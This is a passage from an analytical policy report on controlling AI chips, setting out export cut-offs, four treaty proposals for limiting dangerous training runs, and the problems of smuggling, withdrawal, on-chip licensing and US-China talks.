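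The Financial Times reported in April that British officials had drawn up proposals to persuade Anthropic to expand in London. Britain could offer offices and a stock-exchange listing, but it had far too little compute to replace what Anthropic rented from the three American firms.

### The June 2026 order

In June, an American export order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic, the supplier in this case, shut them off for everyone, including Americans, until the order ended on 30 June.

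The company over-complied on a large scale, but it may have had no practical alternative. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Millions of foreign nationals live in the United States, and many work for American companies that use AI models through a shared account. An online service usually knows a customer's email address and payment card, neither of which proves citizenship. A provider that cannot separate lawful from unlawful users has to serve all of them or none, and the penalty for serving unlawful users is usually larger than the loss from a few weeks without sales.

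The November rule is more workable because it restricts corporate customers by the location of their headquarters, which a data centre can look up. Large clusters have few customers, so a data centre can drop the restricted ones and keep the rest. The June order also did not distinguish between an ally's citizens and a rival's. A British or Japanese company that had built its products on the two models lost access to them as abruptly as a Chinese one would have.

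European governments had been trying to reduce this kind of exposure since 2025. In January 2026, for example, France announced that its civil servants would replace American video-call services with a state-built one by 2027. Replacing a video-call service is much easier than replacing a leading AI model or the compute to run one.

American providers have offered promises instead. In April 2025 Microsoft pledged to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that commitment into its contracts with European governments. The pledge has some value because a provider that sues may also delay complying, but American judges would still decide the outcome. Anthropic waited four weeks for its first ruling against the Pentagon, and it kept its compute in the meantime only because its suppliers chose to keep serving it.

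## Plans to enforce AI agreements by withholding chips

Most cut-offs so far have served one state's military or commercial interests. Several plans would use the same control over chips to stop anyone from training an AI system too dangerous to control. They measure the size of a training run by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it takes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in realistic use, so 10,000 H100s would take a little over a day to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about four months for 10²⁶.

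### Four plans

The first plan copies the rules for nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members may export such material only to states that let the International Atomic Energy Agency check how they use it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency to check how countries regulate large training runs, and a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed the agency's checks. A country that failed could qualify later. The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which might need reports from only six companies. Random audits and security features in the chips would follow, and members would refuse to supply outsiders only in the last stage.

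*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared and monitored buildings. The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods.

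Members of this treaty could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Council. Sales of either to non-members would be refused by default. Non-members could still rent monitored chips inside member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" made of many separate controls. Governments would cap the number of AI chips that factories produce, give each foreign buyer a quota, and require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers. The chips would stop working after a set number of operations unless the owner obtained a new licence.

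*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes chip controls mainly against terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the great powers to restrain each other instead by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

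| Condition | Belfield | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Strong for most importers, weakening for China | Strong for everyone except the two leaders | Covers old chips too, if licensing works | Strong against terrorists and small states |
| Credibility | Supply returns if a country complies | Members can normally buy, outsiders cannot | A chip stops when its licence runs out | Matters little, because the aim is denial |
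| Coalition | A few supplier states, all friendly to Washington | Two leaders, each with a veto | Could meet under the G7, OECD or UN | Washington, with China acting from self-interest |
| Third power | China can supply outsiders | None, unless a leader protects a partner | Depends on whether China joins | China, if it tolerates smuggling |
| Firms | The last recorded holder answers for a missing chip | Inspectors follow chips from the factory | Makers need production licences | Sellers account for where chips go |

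### With China or without it

Belfield thinks China would probably stay out because of its quarrel with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He answers the objection that the plan would antagonise Beijing by noting that the Secure Chips Agreement would give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. That offer has lost some of its value since he wrote, because Beijing has kept most of the H200 chips licensed by Washington waiting in Hong Kong. China would also have to let an agency run by American allies judge its AI laws.

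A coalition without China leaves out the third power best able to supply the target. Suppose a cut-off would do a country 100 units of harm, the coalition is 60 percentage points more likely to impose it if the country refuses a demand than if it complies, and China can replace 40% of what the country loses. The coalition can then demand a concession that harms the country by up to 36 units. If China joined and smugglers replaced only 10%, the limit would rise to 54. China has few chips to spare, so its joining would make little difference today, but the difference would grow with Huawei's output.

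Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether the body in charge of export controls would meet under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations. Of the three, China belongs only to the United Nations, so the choice would largely determine whether the power to withhold chips was directed at a major power outside the group.

Rivals have jointly withheld dangerous technology before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. But members made exceptions for their partners. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule at Washington's urging. After joining the group in 2004, China built more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement covered them.

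The draft AI treaty could have the same weakness. Its Council must agree unanimously to order a surprise inspection or find that a country has broken the rules, so China could block action against a partner such as Pakistan, and the United States could do the same for Israel or the United Arab Emirates. A developer in such a country might keep its chips even if no third power stayed outside the coalition.

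GPS-Bench (2026), a simulation in which language-model agents form coalitions to control chips, found more willingness to cooperate across political lines than the nuclear record might suggest. Of its 72 coalitions, 37 included members of different blocs. But the agents don't lose sales or answer to voters, and language models may repeat what people have written about diplomacy without predicting what governments would do. The figure also means little unless it is compared with chance. If a computer picked three countries at random from eight split evenly between two blocs, the group would include both blocs 86% of the time. Against that baseline, a rate of about half would suggest that the agents preferred their own side.

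### When the violator makes chips

Belfield argues that supplier states would refuse to sell to a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers by leaving them unregulated, because the haven would undercut their own companies and endanger their citizens. This is plausible for a small importer, but it is harder to see who would withhold chips from the United States or China.

If the United States broke the draft treaty, Taiwan could stop shipping chips and the Netherlands could stop shipping lithography machines. But Taiwan relies on American weapons, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML relies on American parts. Scher and colleagues would like Taiwan to follow the treaty without being a party to it, as it now does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would settle how inspectors get access to its factories but would not protect it from American retaliation. China could withhold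 rare earths instead. Doing so in 2025 led the United States to suspend a new rule, but a government that believed it was about to win a race to superintelligence would probably accept a shortage of rare-earth magnets.

If China broke the treaty, the coalition would have little left to take away, because the United States and its allies already withhold the best chips and chipmaking machines. Under the treaty, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips again while Washington kept its veto over the machines, so over time China would depend more on imports and have more to lose. Beijing would probably notice this and keep buying from Huawei.

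Scher and colleagues would also let any member take "Protective Actions" where there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These would start with sanctions and could go as far as cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing data centres. That member would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a promise not to retaliate is much harder to believe between two states that have them.

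To deter violations by the great powers, then, the treaty ends up relying on the threat of sabotage, much as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does. Withholding chips can still help by limiting the number of countries that need to be deterred.

### Smuggling and stockpiles

Belfield gives two reasons not to worry much about evasion. Chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, and most assessments in 2024 found that smuggling was relatively small. The first reason is strong for a company that wants to stay at the frontier. It is weaker for a country that only wants to cross a fixed danger threshold, which it can do with old chips if it has enough of them or enough time. As for smuggling, Scher and colleagues estimated a year later that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

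A stricter limit on training compute is safer if countries obey it, but smugglers need fewer chips to break it. At the speed given above, a country would need about 400 H100s to perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, but nearly 40,000 to perform 10²⁶, the level at which Belfield proposes that governments scrutinise a training run. The roughly 9,000 chips that one Indian company shipped to Russia in 2024 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days, but would take about four months to perform 10²⁶.

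The number of chips needed also falls as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that 400 chips can train in a month now would need only about 15 chips after three years, which is fewer than the treaty would monitor. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and better chips, which is much more intrusive than any export control.

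The plan is to look for hidden chips inside member states using sales records, electricity use, satellite images, interviews and rewards for people who hand chips in. The largest clusters are expected to be found first.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Days needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
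| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

On this schedule, the authorities would find each cluster at about the time it could complete a banned run. That leaves almost no margin for delay, and an owner could finish before being found by starting before the treaty took effect or by splitting one run across several sites. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. A government acting in good faith could miss this deadline because small clusters are hard to find.

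### Leaving the agreement

North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, so a treaty that allows withdrawal has to deal with members that build up supplies and then quit. The draft treaty requires a year's notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. The Council could also limit world chip production to keep any state from building up a large stock before it leaves.

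These terms would work against a country with a few imported data centres. A great power that had decided to race would have no reason to give up its chips before leaving, and could break the treaty without notice. The restriction on chipmaking machines is more useful in that case, because a factory could keep supplying a state that had left the treaty long after its imported chips were obsolete.

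Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running. Members could also place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner withdrew.

A mutual switch, which would let the United States and China each shut down the other's data centres, would strengthen the threat of a cut-off by making it immediate and very damaging. It would equally weaken the assurance that a country keeping the agreement won't be cut off, because each side would have to trust the other not to use the switch during a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing summoned Nvidia in 2025 over the possibility of a remote control in the H20 chip, and Congress would object just as much to giving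 China a switch for American data centres.

### Whether hardware could replace trust

Export controls mostly stop future deliveries, but chips that need a licence to run could also be cut off after delivery. In the "offline licensing" that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a chip counts its own operations and slows down or stops when its allowance runs out. The owner applies for another licence, which can arrive on a physical device if the data centre has no internet connection. A regulator could refuse the licence if the chip had moved to a banned country. Developers that own their chips would then be almost as exposed to a cut-off as those that rent them.

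Chip makers could add the quick version of this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a well-funded state could easily defeat it by tampering with the software or forging licences. The stronger version puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything the chip does. It would take several years to develop, and an AI developer might still evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones.

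Ansari compared 20 such mechanisms and found that those most useful for checking a treaty are the least developed. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, then four more years to deploy them widely enough. A programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then China may make many more advanced chips outside any system the allies designed, so the controls could arrive after the allies' hold on chip supply has weakened.

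In one design Ansari describes, thousands of tiny security blocks spread across an H100 chip would take up less than 1% of its area. Other methods are available sooner. Software can already identify AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested it on customers who were not trying to hide, and nobody has systematically measured how well it works against deliberate evasion.

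Limiting the speed of links between chips is another possible shortcut, since training needs much faster links than answering users' requests does. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors impose such limits so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more doubtful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have trained large models across links about a hundred times slower than earlier methods needed, with similar results. Until better tools exist, the draft treaty relies on inspectors in the buildings and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

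Ansari argues that these devices need only reveal tampering, as a broken seal does in a nuclear plant, and need not be unbreakable. That is a reasonable standard for an inspector, but evidence of tampering helps only if governments act on it, and the Toshiba case under CoCom suggests that they may be slow to do so even when they share an enemy. Good hardware could remove much of the need to trust a rival's declarations, but governments would still have to trust whoever issues the licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want the designs of the strongest devices to be public, and want a body that all sides accept to approve any changes.

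### The dialogue of September 2026

The United States and China have taken a small first step towards talks of this kind. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different name suggests that Beijing was less keen than Washington to make superintelligence the main subject, though it may matter little.

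As announced, the arrangement commits the two governments to talk and to have a way of reaching each other when something goes wrong. It doesn't limit training, give either side a right to inspect the other's data centres, or commit either to sell or withhold chips. Scher and colleagues describe six stages toward safe superintelligence. Secure channels between officials come in the second, when each government would also tell the other in confidence where its large data centres are, how much capacity they have and when it plans a very large training run. Binding limits don't come until the third stage.

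The dialogue did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls either. Less than two months after announcing the dialogue, the US government published the rule that restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad.
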